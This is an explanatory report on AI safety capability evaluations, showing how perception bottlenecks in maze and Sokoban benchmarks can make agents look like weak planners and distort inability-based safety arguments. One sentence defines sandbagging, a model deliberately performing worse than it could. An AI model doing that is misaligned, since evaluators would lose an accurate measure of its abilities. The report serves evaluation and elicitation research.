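# Perception bottlenecks that hide planning ability in safety evaluations

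## How a poor interface can make a capable agent look incapable

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups run these evaluations before and after a model's release. In safety work, they use the results to judge whether the model could cause serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a weapon. Many of the systems they test are agents, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as general-purpose AI systems that can act, plan and delegate towards a goal with little or no human oversight.

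An agent can work on a task only through an interface, which is everything between the model and the task: the form in which the model receives the situation (such as a screenshot or a grid of characters), the actions it can take, and what it may remember. The harness is the software that feeds the model observations, carries out its actions, and manages its memory and tools. Usage varies, however. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" for the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model, and "harness" for the machinery that hosts and grades the agent, though it notes that the boundary is blurry in practice.

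An agent needs at least two abilities, perception and planning, to succeed through any interface. Perception is extracting the relevant facts from the input, such as which cells of a maze are walls. Planning is choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, given those facts and the rules. A failure of either can cause a low score, and the score alone doesn't show which one failed. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% of mazes from pictures but 90% when given the correct grid as text.

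### Why a false low score is the dangerous error

Several AI companies have published safety policies that tie a model's safeguards to its measured ability. If tests show that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, the company may release it without the protections that a more capable model would need. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, because it claims the model is safe on the grounds that it could not do the harm even if asked. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require proof that the model is well-behaved or that its guardrails hold.

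A safety argument based on a model's inability is only as good as the evidence of that inability. Overestimating the model's ability costs money through a late release or needless safeguards, but underestimating it can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. An underestimate is also hard to catch, because a failed task looks the same whether the model lacked the ability or a flaw in the test prevented the model from showing it. Users with a better harness may be the ones who discover the ability, and if they have downloaded the model's weights, the developer cannot withdraw the model. Evaluators guard against underestimates with elicitation, which means working on prompts, tools, harness or fine-tuning to bring out a model's best performance. Some policies also add a safety buffer, a margin between measured ability and the level they treat as dangerous.

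Evaluations sometimes score agents too low, and Kirgis and colleagues collected documented cases from several evaluation groups. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overly strict grading in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Giving agents tools they lacked often improved their performance by more than 10%. The collection also includes scores that were too high, for example because agents found the answers online, so we can't assume that every score is too low.

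A hidden ability is one that a model has but a given test does not show, and that the same model could use with a better interface. This differs from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could.

### One step of an agent's work

Suppose an agent has to cancel one order in a web shop's back office. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model outputs an action, and the harness carries it out and sends a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent stops or runs out of steps.

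The agent first has to see which row of the table holds the order. If it reads the row above, every later step concerns the wrong customer. Next it needs a model of the situation, which means knowing how the page will respond to each action. For example, it has to know that the grey "cancel" button stays disabled until someone picks a reason from a menu. An agent can see every element correctly and still get this wrong. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests the two abilities separately on game boards. It tests seeing by asking what a marked cell contains and where it is, and it tests the model of the situation by naming one move and asking where the player ends up.

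The agent then has to plan, which means putting the steps in sequence (open the order, choose a reason, cancel, confirm) and avoiding any that it cannot undo. Safety evaluators usually want to know about this ability, but it is only one of several that the task requires.

A sound plan can still fail for trivial reasons when the agent acts on it. If a model reports positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and the harness treats them as pixels, nearly every click misses. Some results in *PointerBench* (2026), a test of clicking the right spot on a screen, look very much like this. Claude Fable 5 succeeded 83.2% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose raw outputs were not converted to the test's coordinate frame, succeeded 0.2% of the time. Gemini also solved 79 of 100 mazes from pictures in Rodríguez Salgado's tests, so an inability to interpret images is unlikely to explain its low score.

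Finally, the harness controls the model's memory, which is how much of the earlier screens and actions it can still see at the next step. If the harness drops too much, the agent may lose the order number or keep reopening the same page until it hits the step limit. Kirgis and colleagues report that when timeouts cut agents off in a similar way, small gains in efficiency produce large differences in accuracy.

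A grader records a pass or a fail, and it records the same fail whether the agent chose the wrong row, misunderstood a button, planned badly, gave click coordinates in the wrong units or forgot an order number. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want evaluators to read the logs of what agents did as well as count the passes.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks make the problem worse. Suppose an agent plans perfectly but must perceive the situation correctly at each of *n* steps, and does so with probability *p* each time. It completes the task with probability *p*^*n*. For 50 steps, that is about 36% when *p* is 0.98 and about 90% when *p* is 0.998.

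| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.998 | 98% | 90% | 67% |

Improving the agent's perceptual accuracy by less than two percentage points would raise its score from 36% to 90%, with no change in planning. An evaluator who saw only the 36% might well conclude that the agent was a mediocre planner.

Zhang and colleagues measured a similar effect. They had a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, follow a player through a list of 20 moves and report the position after each one. After five moves, 56.5% of its answers were still entirely correct when the board was given as a picture, compared with 83.7% when it was given as text. If the error rate were constant, accuracy per move would be about 89% from pictures and 96.5% from text.

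The formula assumes that errors are independent, that each one is fatal, and that the agent never recovers, but none of these assumptions quite holds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark of questions that most people find easy, measures how often a model gets all sixteen answers right when it attempts each of four close variants of a question four times. GPT-6.2 Astra answers correctly on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen right about 70% of the time (0.978^16), but it does so 92.4% of the time because errors cluster. Roughly half of the models' shortfall on this measure comes from questions that a model failed on every attempt. An agent whose errors clustered in the same way would always fail some tasks, because of one screen that it could not read, and complete others without error.

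Agents can also recover from some mistakes. A new screenshot may show that the last click opened the wrong page, and the agent can go back unless it has already deleted something or set off an alarm. Some misreadings also do no harm. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu found perception errors in 29% of a leading model's correct answers to reasoning questions about images. So real agents should do better than the formula predicts from their average accuracy. Small differences still grow, though. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on sixteen.

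### Testing the same task as picture and as text

One way to find out whether perception is the problem is to remove most of it. The evaluator gives the model the same task twice, once as an image and once in a text-rendered version, with the state written out in characters. Zhang and colleagues define the visual cost of a task as the difference:

visual cost = accuracy with text input − accuracy with image input

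In the maze example above, visual errors lower Claude Opus 4.7's score by 59 points. It still failed 10% of the mazes when given the correct grid, and those failures must have some other cause, such as planning. If a model does badly both with and without the correct grid, improving its vision alone will not be enough.

A small gap between a model's scores from text and from images does not prove that it perceives images well. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. When it had to write out the whole plan at once, it solved 8.9% of levels from text and 1.3% from images, a gap of 7.6 points. On mazes, which are easier to plan, and with an updated view of the board every few moves, the gap was 37.7 points. The model perceived Sokoban no better than the mazes. The gap was smaller because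 it solved so few Sokoban levels even from text that poor perception could lower its score by at most 8.9 points.

The comparison is fair only if both versions present the same problem, and the text may omit information that the picture contains. For example, a written list of the buttons on a web page may leave out a chart that the task depends on. The text score is then too low, so the penalty for using images looks smaller than it is, or even negative. The penalty can also be negative when the text omits nothing. GPT-6.1 solved 89.3% of Zhang and colleagues' mazes from images and 82.2% from text, although both versions contained the same information. Perhaps vertical positions were harder for the model to work out from a string of text than from an image.

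The opposite danger is that the text description gives the model part of the solution. A maze written as a list of junctions and the corridors between them is already partly solved, and so is a game screen that comes with a list of legal moves. A model's success with such help is weak evidence of how it would plan without it. Zhang and colleagues limit the risk by writing each board out cell by cell and keeping the prompts identical except for the sentence that describes the input format. Even a plain grid provides some help, because it already divides the picture into cells.

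Language models have also had far more practice in training with text than with pictures of mazes, and they seem to fall back on it. Rodríguez Salgado found that models typically turned the image into a text grid and then searched it in words, one step at a time, even after he told them not to. A text grid therefore suits the one search method they already use. A high score on a text grid shows real planning ability in text, but it does not show that the model could plan equally well in a scene that is hard to turn into characters, such as a crowded street. How much this matters depends on the threat. Someone who attacks a computer network can do much of the work by typing commands, so the text score is probably the better guide to that threat.

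### How well models see in late 2026

The evidence is mixed on whether the newest models see well enough for this problem to disappear soon. Humanity's First Exam, published in November 2026, has 544 questions, 316 of them with images. It kept a group of questions only if at least three of four people could solve the group's original question without tools. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounts (23%). An AI judge classified the errors, and a second judge from another company agreed with it on the cause in 84% of cases. The share of perception errors is high partly because most of the questions contain an image, but the models also did clearly worse on those questions.

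More reasoning also did little to improve vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its score for sixteen right answers rose only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions. Evaluators should not expect a larger thinking budget to fix an agent's poor visual perception.

Results are much bleaker on PerceptionBench, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 questions, each of which isolates one of ten basic visual skills. They tested sixteen leading models in July 2026, and none reached 60%. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* reprints the official leaderboard's scores by skill as of 21 September, which show GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.7% for locating things, 62.4% for counting and 55.5% for judging depth.

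Part of the gap between the two benchmarks comes from the age of the models. The PerceptionBench scores come from models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are older than the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models at the top of Humanity's First Exam. Vision has improved between versions. On that exam's vision questions, Claude Fable 5.1 got all sixteen answers right 30.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

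The choice of questions probably matters more. GPT-6 Astra got 96.8% on Humanity's First Exam with one attempt per question. It got only 65.6% on a test released the same month, even though *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was right. Three people had answered each of that test's 2,876 questions correctly, so both tests are easy for humans. The text-only questions in Humanity's First Exam cannot explain the difference, because GPT-6 Astra would have got more than 94% of the image questions right even if all its errors had been on them.

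The tests differ in how their questions were chosen. A question qualified for Humanity's First Exam if any one of a handful of models from the first half of 2026, some of them small and cheap, failed it once in four attempts. Newer models can now answer many of these questions. Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already mastered, while Lin and colleagues started from the mistakes that leading models made on 42 older benchmarks. The tests also cover different visual skills. On HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on fine-grained discrimination but only 27.5% on counting. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) concentrates on tasks that need repeated looking, such as counting the regions in a drawing. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of its 85 problems (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%.

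To find out whether poor perception spoiled a particular test, an evaluator has to check how well the model reads the actual screens in that test. A general vision score isn't enough, because a model that sees almost everything it needs to find a few large buttons may be almost unable to count small objects in a cluttered image.

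## Mazes shown as pictures and as text grids

Mazes suit this kind of check because the whole task fits in one image and a short program can compute the right answer. Rodríguez Salgado's *MazeBench* (2026) contains 110 computer-generated mazes on grids from 5×5 to 20×20. Each is a picture with a start, a goal, walls and sometimes trap tiles that the route must avoid. To solve a maze, a model must correctly state whether a route exists and, if one does, give the length of the shortest route and list its steps. The prompt forbids outside tools and code.

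The core set has 100 mazes, and a further ten, each 20×20, are meant to be very hard. Eight of the core mazes are nearly empty grids that serve as controls. At least 14 of the 100 core mazes have no route, so a model that always answered "no route" would score at least 14% on them.

Rodríguez Salgado tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, several of them at more than one level of reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the core set from pictures, GPT-5.4 solved 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79%. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% at best, and the Claude 4.6 generation solved between 2% and 6%, which is worse than answering "no route" every time. An evaluator who saw only these scores would conclude that the Claude models could hardly plan.

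### What changed when Claude got the grid as text

Rodríguez Salgado then gave two Claude models the same 100 mazes as correct text grids, with one character each for the start, the goal, open floor, walls and traps. The table compares the results with GPT-5.5's scores from pictures. The last column shows the average number of tokens each model produced per maze. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

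| Model | Reasoning effort | Input | Mazes solved | Tokens per maze (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | none | picture | 6 | 860 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | low | text grid | 80 | 2,580 |
| Opus 4.7 | low | picture | 31 | 4,090 |
| Opus 4.7 | medium | picture | 29 | 5,000 |
| Opus 4.7 | low | text grid | 90 | 2,060 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | picture | 15 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | low | picture | 92 | 1,010 |
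| GPT-5.5 | medium | picture | 96 | 2,090 |

Opus 4.7 ran at low reasoning effort in both conditions, and it solved 59 more mazes from text than from pictures while writing half as much. With 100 mazes in each condition, sampling error could shift that difference by about 11 points either way, which is far too little to explain it.

Sonnet 4.6's jump from 6% with pictures to 80% with text is harder to interpret because its reasoning setting also changed, from no reasoning budget to low effort. The extra reasoning could account for much of the 74-point gain, since GPT-5.5 gained 77 points from the same change in effort while using pictures throughout.

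Still, the Claude models misread the pictures. Shown a 5×5 maze with no walls, Sonnet 4.6 reported a 6×6 grid and Opus 4.6 a 7×7 one. Opus 4.6 also took an 8×8 maze for 10×10 and a 9×9 maze for 11×11. The 9×9 maze had no route, but the model confidently gave a 14-step path that ran through walls. Opus 4.6 made each grid two rows and two columns too large, which looks more like miscounting than an inability to see the maze. Stating the grid's size in the prompt might fix part of the problem. More thinking did not help Opus 4.7, which solved slightly fewer mazes from pictures at medium effort than at low effort.

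The text score also depends on how the text represents the maze. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 5×5 mazes. It solved 86% when given a list of which cells connect to which, but only 34% when given a grid of characters. The list spares the model from working out the connections itself, but the size of the difference suggests that a poor score on a text grid can hide ability too.

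Text does not remove every reading error either. Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, tested three older models, including GPT-4o. The models did best with lists of open cells' coordinates and worst with pictures. In failed attempts at solving mazes from coordinates, the first error was choosing the wrong branch at a junction in 59% of cases and a local mistake, such as stepping into a wall, in 39%.

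They also tried a harness in which a program walked the corridors and backed out of dead ends, and the model only chose a direction at each junction. This raised GPT-4o's success by up to 92 points on medium-sized mazes. Much of that gain came from the program, because remembering to leave a dead end is part of planning a route. A plain text grid gives no such help, so Opus 4.7's 90% is much better evidence of the model's own ability.

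### How one wrong cell ruins a correct search

Because the models copy the picture into a text grid before they search it, a single copying error can spoil the answer, as a small maze shows:

```
      1  2  3  4  5
 1    S  .  .  .  #
 2    .  #  #  .  .
 3    .  #  G  #  .
 4    .  #  .  #  .
 5    .  .  .  #  .
```

Breadth-first search lists every cell one step from the start, then every new cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. Here it follows two branches. One goes along the top and down the right side to a dead end. The other goes down four cells, right two and up two, and reaches the goal, G, in eight steps.

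If the model copies the wall in row 2, column 3 as open floor, the same search reaches G in four steps: right, right, down, down. That route is valid in the copied maze, but the third move hits a wall in the real one. If the model instead copies the floor in row 5, column 2 as a wall, the search correctly finds that the copied maze has no route, and the answer is wrong again. 11 of the 23 cells other than S and G would each make the answer wrong if misread. Four are walls that would open a false shortcut, and seven are floor cells on the only route.

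The models' written searches are less orderly than this. Rodríguez Salgado calls them breadth-first search in prose, but his example from Opus 4.6 looks more like trial and error. The model proposes a whole route, notices a wall, tries another, counts the steps and keeps the shortest route found. This can take much more work than breadth-first search, which visits each cell once, because the number of possible routes can double at every fork.

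### GPT models needed room to think

The GPT models had the opposite problem. Without a reasoning budget, both solved all eight of the nearly empty control mazes, but GPT-5.5 solved only seven of the other 92 and GPT-5.4 only four, for totals of 15 and 12. At low effort, GPT-5.5 solved 92 of the 100 from the same pictures. It could evidently get the information it needed from most of them, so poor vision is not a good explanation for its 15% score without a reasoning budget.

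The control mazes are weak evidence about vision because they contain hardly any walls to misread. The extra tokens may also have helped GPT-5.5 copy the grid as well as search it. A text-grid test without a reasoning budget would separate these two effects, but only the two Claude models were tested on text grids, both at low effort. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose mazes involved no pictures. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed almost all of their 5×5 mazes when it had to answer directly, but solved 78% when the prompt told it to reason step by step first. Searching a maze therefore seems to require written steps even when the model doesn't have to read a picture.

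This is clearest in mazes without a route, where a model has to rule out every possible path instead of finding just one. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 wrongly reported a route in 25 of 28 such cases, compared with six at medium reasoning effort.

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect this. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, puts its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. If a widely held conjecture in the field is right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot decide in a single pass whether two points are connected in networks of every size. Writing out steps gets around this limit because the model can build on its own intermediate results.

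The limit may not matter for small mazes, though. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that 32 layers are enough to decide whether a route exists in networks of up to 128 points, and that 80 layers are enough for about 2.1 billion. If each cell is a point, 32 layers could handle an 11×11 maze and 80 could easily handle a 20×20 one. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and listing the shortest route is a harder task. Still, the proof means that GPT-5.5's 15% isn't a fixed limit for models of this type, and a later model might do much better without writing anything down.

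### Why the 20×20 mazes were too much

GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved only four of the ten hardest mazes, and three of those four had no route. These mazes are difficult partly because of their size. A 20×20 grid has 400 cells, nearly five times as many as a 9×9 grid, and the model has to copy them all before it can search. If it spends 15 tokens on each cell, copying the grid once takes 6,000 tokens. The test stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens, which leaves little room for a second attempt. Copying errors also become more likely as the grid grows. A model that reads 99.9% of cells correctly would copy a 5×5 maze perfectly 97.5% of the time, but a 20×20 maze only 67% of the time.

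Rodríguez Salgado takes these failures as direct evidence that the models search until their token budget runs out, but only two of GPT-5.5's six failures hit the limit. In another, the model wrongly concluded that a maze with a 41-step route had no route, perhaps because it gave up early. In the remaining three, it gave the correct length but the wrong route. One of these mazes needed only 28 steps, yet the model solved one that needed 37, so length alone doesn't decide the outcome. Misreading cells or making mistakes when writing out the route seem just as likely to be the cause.

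The limit is also the evaluator's choice, and it is strict. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), reports a limit eight times as high, 65,536 reasoning tokens, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model sometimes used them all. The two mazes on which GPT-5.5 ran out of tokens are therefore little evidence of what it could do with more.

### Does searching in words count as planning?

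Rodríguez Salgado argues that high scores on these mazes are not evidence of visual planning, because the models search by brute force, whereas people trace a path with their eyes and recognise dead ends as a whole. When he told GPT-5.4 to trace the path visually instead, it solved 17 of 20 mazes, compared with 19 under the usual prompt. That difference is too small to mean much.

He is probably right about how the models work, but he overestimates people. Solving a maze in one's head usually takes several steps, as Semizer, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Effects of maze appearance on maze solving*. People follow a path to a junction, choose a branch, and go back if it leads nowhere. Peripheral vision gives them an advantage, because they can see some way ahead and don't need to examine every cell, but they still have to search. The paper also reviews earlier experiments, which found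 that people take longer when the route is longer or has more turns. Its own experiments found that appearance matters too, since people were slower when the paths were thick or the walls wavy.

People are not always much faster than models, either. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, participants solved 95% of small grid mazes in under 20 seconds. GPT-5.5 took an average of 28.6 seconds on MazeBench's core set at medium effort. This comparison is rough because the mazes were different, and MazeBench has no human times for a direct comparison.

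Researchers who study automated planning don't require a plan to be visual. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, accept any sequence of actions that a checking program confirms will reach the goal. By that standard, searching in words is planning, and it can work well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from text and without tools, solved 245 of their 360 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. With all meaningful names replaced by random strings, Gemini still solved 231, so it wasn't relying mainly on familiar words.

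Models can plan in pictures, but the evidence so far doesn't show that this works better than planning in words. *Visual Planning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that had never seen text to draw each successive state of a maze. It solved 74.5% of the mazes, compared with 60.9% for a model trained to answer in words and 21.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training. However, the drawing model reached that score only after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. When both trained models had learned only from worked examples, the drawing model scored 59.0%, slightly below the one that used words. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested video models on drawing a route through a maze. Veo 3.1, a general-purpose model, succeeded 26% of the time, while a model trained specially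 for such puzzles reached 72.2%.

For most safety evaluations, the dispute matters less than it seems. If an agent finds a way through a company's network, the damage is the same whether it pictured the route or found it by trial and error over a thousand tokens. But the evaluator needs to know how the score depends on the reasoning budget. GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes without extra reasoning and 92 with about 900 more tokens per maze, which cost almost nothing and which an attacker would certainly pay for. A test without a reasoning budget would have missed most of the mazes the model could solve.

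The method a model uses matters more when time is short. GPT-5.5 took an average of 91 seconds on the 20×20 mazes, which may be fast enough for planning an intrusion but is too slow for steering a drone through a building. Newer models may read simple boards well enough that copying errors are no longer a problem, since GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash do about as well with pictures as with text on Zhang and colleagues' mazes. But reading the board more accurately doesn't make a long search faster.

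A model's written search may not show an evaluator how the model plans. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 30×30 mazes, using the recorded steps of a standard search algorithm. The models often gave a correct route after a written search that broke the algorithm's rules. Models trained on search records from the wrong mazes did about as well as those trained on the correct records. The models had only half a billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to GPT-5.5 or Claude. Still, an evaluator can't treat a tidy written search as proof that the model found its route that way, or a muddled one as proof that it cannot plan.

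## Sokoban tested one stage at a time

A model's written search is a poor guide to what went wrong, so Zhang and colleagues tested each stage of the task with its own questions. Their benchmark, GridProbe, uses the puzzle Sokoban. The player must get every box onto a goal, but can push only one box at a time and can never pull. Pushing a box into a corner that isn't a goal causes a deadlock, because the box can never leave.

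Deadlocks make Sokoban a harder test of planning than a maze, where a player who takes a wrong turn can walk back. Nor is there a simple pattern to repeat, as there is in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, according to Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*. Here is a small level, with `@` for the player, `$` for a box, `.` for a goal and `_` for floor:

```
      1  2  3  4  5  6
 1    #  #  #  #  #  #
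 2    #  _  _  .  _  #
 3    #  _  $  _  _  #
 4    #  @  _  _  _  #
 5    #  _  _  _  _  #
 6    #  #  #  #  #  #
```

The solution is up, right, down, right, up. The second move pushes the box one cell to the right, and the last pushes it onto the goal. If the player pushes the box right twice, it hits the right-hand wall and can then only move up and down column 5, which has no goal.

A model that saw the goal one column too far to the right would make this mistake. Its plan would be correct for the board it saw, but the log would show a deadlock, which looks like bad planning.

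GridProbe has four probes, or small tests of a single ability. On this board, with the box's cell marked, they could ask:

| Probe | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | What is in the marked cell? | A box |
| Localization | Where is the marked cell? | Row 3, column 3 |
| Single-step prediction | What happens if the player moves up? | The player walks to row 3, column 2 |
| State tracking | Where is the player after each of the five moves above? | (3,2), (3,3), (4,3), (4,4), (3,4) |

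The main task is to solve 225 levels with one to three boxes. In the single-turn form, the model writes the whole plan at once. In the interactive form, it submits at most three moves per turn, sees the new board, and continues until it solves the level, causes a deadlock, or runs out of moves or turns. Every question has a picture version and a text version that show the same board.

### How each model gets a diagnosis

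Zhang and colleagues assign each model one bottleneck, the stage that they expect to limit its main-task score. They apply three checks in order:

1. The bottleneck is rule application if the model's single-step accuracy from text is not significantly above 40%. Three of the five possible outcomes are blocked moves, so a model that never predicts a blocked move can score at most 40%.
2. Otherwise, the bottleneck is perception if pictures significantly lower the model's score on recognition or localization, and also on interactive Sokoban.
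3. Otherwise, the bottleneck is planning.

The rules test comes first because a model that cannot apply the rules to a text board would fail even with perfect vision. Poor planning is diagnosed by elimination, since none of the probes measures planning directly. The table gives the main results in percent.

| Model | Localization: picture | Localization: text | Single step: text | Interactive Sokoban: picture | Interactive Sokoban: text | Bottleneck |
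|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 89.7 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 85.3 | planning |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.1 | 84.0 | planning |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23.3 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 5.8 | 32.4 | perception |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6 | 81.2 | 28.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | rules |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 11.2 | 24.6 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | rules |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.8 | 24.6 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 | rules |
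| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 20.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | rules |

### The strongest models see the board but get boxes stuck

GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well from pictures as from text, so their failures look like planning failures. As the number of boxes rose from one to three, GPT-6.1's single-turn success fell from 78.7% to 45.3% with pictures and from 77.3% to 53.3% with text. Of the two models' 140 failed interactive attempts, 131 ended in a deadlock. Misreading the board can also cause deadlocks, but misreading cannot explain why the models failed about as often from text.

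GPT-6.1 may still do worse with pictures than with text in interactive Sokoban, where the confidence interval for the drop in its score runs from −2.2 to 10.2 points. Drawing style also affects how well it reads a board. On maze boards with flat colours and no grid lines, it located only 43.3% of marked cells. When rearranging stacks of blocks, it solved 82.0% of the tasks from photo-realistic images and 91.5% from text, a significant difference.

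The answer format affected the results more than the pictures did. GPT-6.1 solved 61.8% of levels from pictures when it had to write the whole plan at once, and 81.3% when it saw the board again every few moves. Seeing the board again probably helped because the model sometimes lost track of the player's position, but each turn also gave it another chance to reason. Either way, the single-turn test understated the model's ability, and better vision would not have corrected that.

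Perception errors may have hurt the previous generation of models much more. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model set subgoals in grid games, including Sokoban, while another chose the moves. When both models were GPT-5.6 Sol, they disagreed about the state of the board at 41.6% of handovers with screenshots, compared with 2.5% with text. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and GPT-5.6 Terra choosing the moves, supplying the true facts raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%. Those facts included whether the conditions for an action were met, so some of the gain may have come from doing part of the models' reasoning for them.

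### A model that cannot count rows and columns

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the correct position of a marked cell 23.3% of the time from pictures and 83.3% from text. When Zhang and colleagues printed row and column numbers along the edges of the picture, its accuracy from pictures rose to 75.4%. Evidently, the model could detect the marked cell and read the numbers, but it could not reliably count rows and columns to locate the cell without them.

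Its errors fit this explanation. Accuracy fell from 40.4% on 6×6 boards to 8.8% on 12×12 boards, where there is more to count, and nearly half of its wrong answers named a cell next to the correct one. The Claude models similarly misjudged the size of MazeBench's grids, and *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that five older models could not count the rows and columns of simple game boards. *Seeing Without Understanding* (Jin, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models misread a board, neighbouring pieces tend to shift together in the same direction. A miscounted row or column would have that effect.

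These errors carried over to the later stages. The Qwen model's single-step accuracy fell from 81.0% with text to 50.0% with pictures, mostly because the model applied the rules to a board it had misread. In 78% of its wrong answers from pictures, it also put the player in the wrong starting cell.

The printed numbers also raised the model's success rate in interactive Sokoban from 5.8% to 18.7%, with no change to the model itself. The model clearly had hidden ability, and anyone who can edit a screenshot could elicit it.

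### Why some models fail even from text

The other four open models scored between 20.3% and 30.0% on single-step prediction from text, where guessing gives 20%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the board and stated what the two cells ahead of the player contained, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct got 98.3% right, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct 96.3% and InternVL3.5-8B 89.0%. These three models can apply the rules but cannot find the relevant cells in a text grid, which is arguably a failure of perception too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rule application limits all four models, which is misleading for these three. Only MiniCPM-V 4.6 still failed without the board, scoring 22.7%, and it never predicted a blocked move.

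The three models also did well with a text format that didn't require the search. In the block-stacking task, the text lists each stack from bottom to top, and the models judged 87% to 99% of single moves correctly.

A model that answers without written reasoning can also appear not to know the rules. The Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL-8B share an architecture, but only the Thinking version reasons before it answers. It scored 81.0% on single-step prediction from text, compared with 22.0% for the Instruct version. The related text-only model Qwen3-8B scored 85.7% with reasoning switched on and 22.3% with it off.

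Other failures came from the format of the input or output. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct produced no valid single-turn plan for any Sokoban level, because it repeated a short cycle of moves until it reached the length limit. Its score of zero is therefore weak evidence of how well it can plan. The same model recognised only 27.5% of marked cells from text, fewer than from pictures, because the mark was in a second grid that it had to line up with the first. When Zhang and colleagues put the mark inside the board, its accuracy rose to 85.8%.

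### How weak planning hides weak perception

The gap between Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's text and picture scores in single-turn Sokoban was small only because the model solved so few levels even from text. The gap grew as planning became easier, although the model located cells about equally badly in Sokoban and maze pictures (23.3% and 27.1%).

| Task | Picture | Text | Visual cost | Visual cost as a share of the text score |
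|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, single-turn | 1.3% | 8.9% | 7.6 points | 85% |
| Sokoban, interactive | 5.8% | 32.4% | 26.6 points | 82% |
| Maze, single-turn | 13.8% | 48.9% | 35.1 points | 72% |
| Maze, interactive | 46.7% | 84.4% | 37.7 points | 45% |

The last column, calculated from the scores, shows the opposite trend. In single-turn Sokoban, switching to pictures cut the model's success rate by 85%, a loss of only 7.6 points. The relative loss was smaller in interactive mazes, probably because a player who misreads the board can walk back. A later version of the model that planned better might therefore gain a lot from a simple visual aid.

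InternVL3.5-8B is a more extreme case. It solved at most 5.3% of Sokoban levels in any setting, but in interactive mazes it solved 65.8% from text and 8.9% from pictures, a difference of 56.9 points. The checks still classify it as limited by rules on mazes, because it got only 39.0% on single-step prediction, where guessing gives 33%. But random moves solve only 7.1% of these mazes, so a model that solves about two thirds of them from text must be able to apply the rules in some form, and the single-step prediction test seems to have missed that ability.

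The same problem limits what earlier paired tests can show. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six games with text descriptions, then added pictures for the games that had them. GPT-4o's average progress fell from 32.3% to 22.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 32.6% to 35.5%. Since the text remained, the fall suggests that the pictures interfered with GPT-4o's play, but it doesn't measure how well the model could play from pictures alone. No model solved any level of the suite's Sokoban-type puzzle, so those levels provide no evidence about perception.

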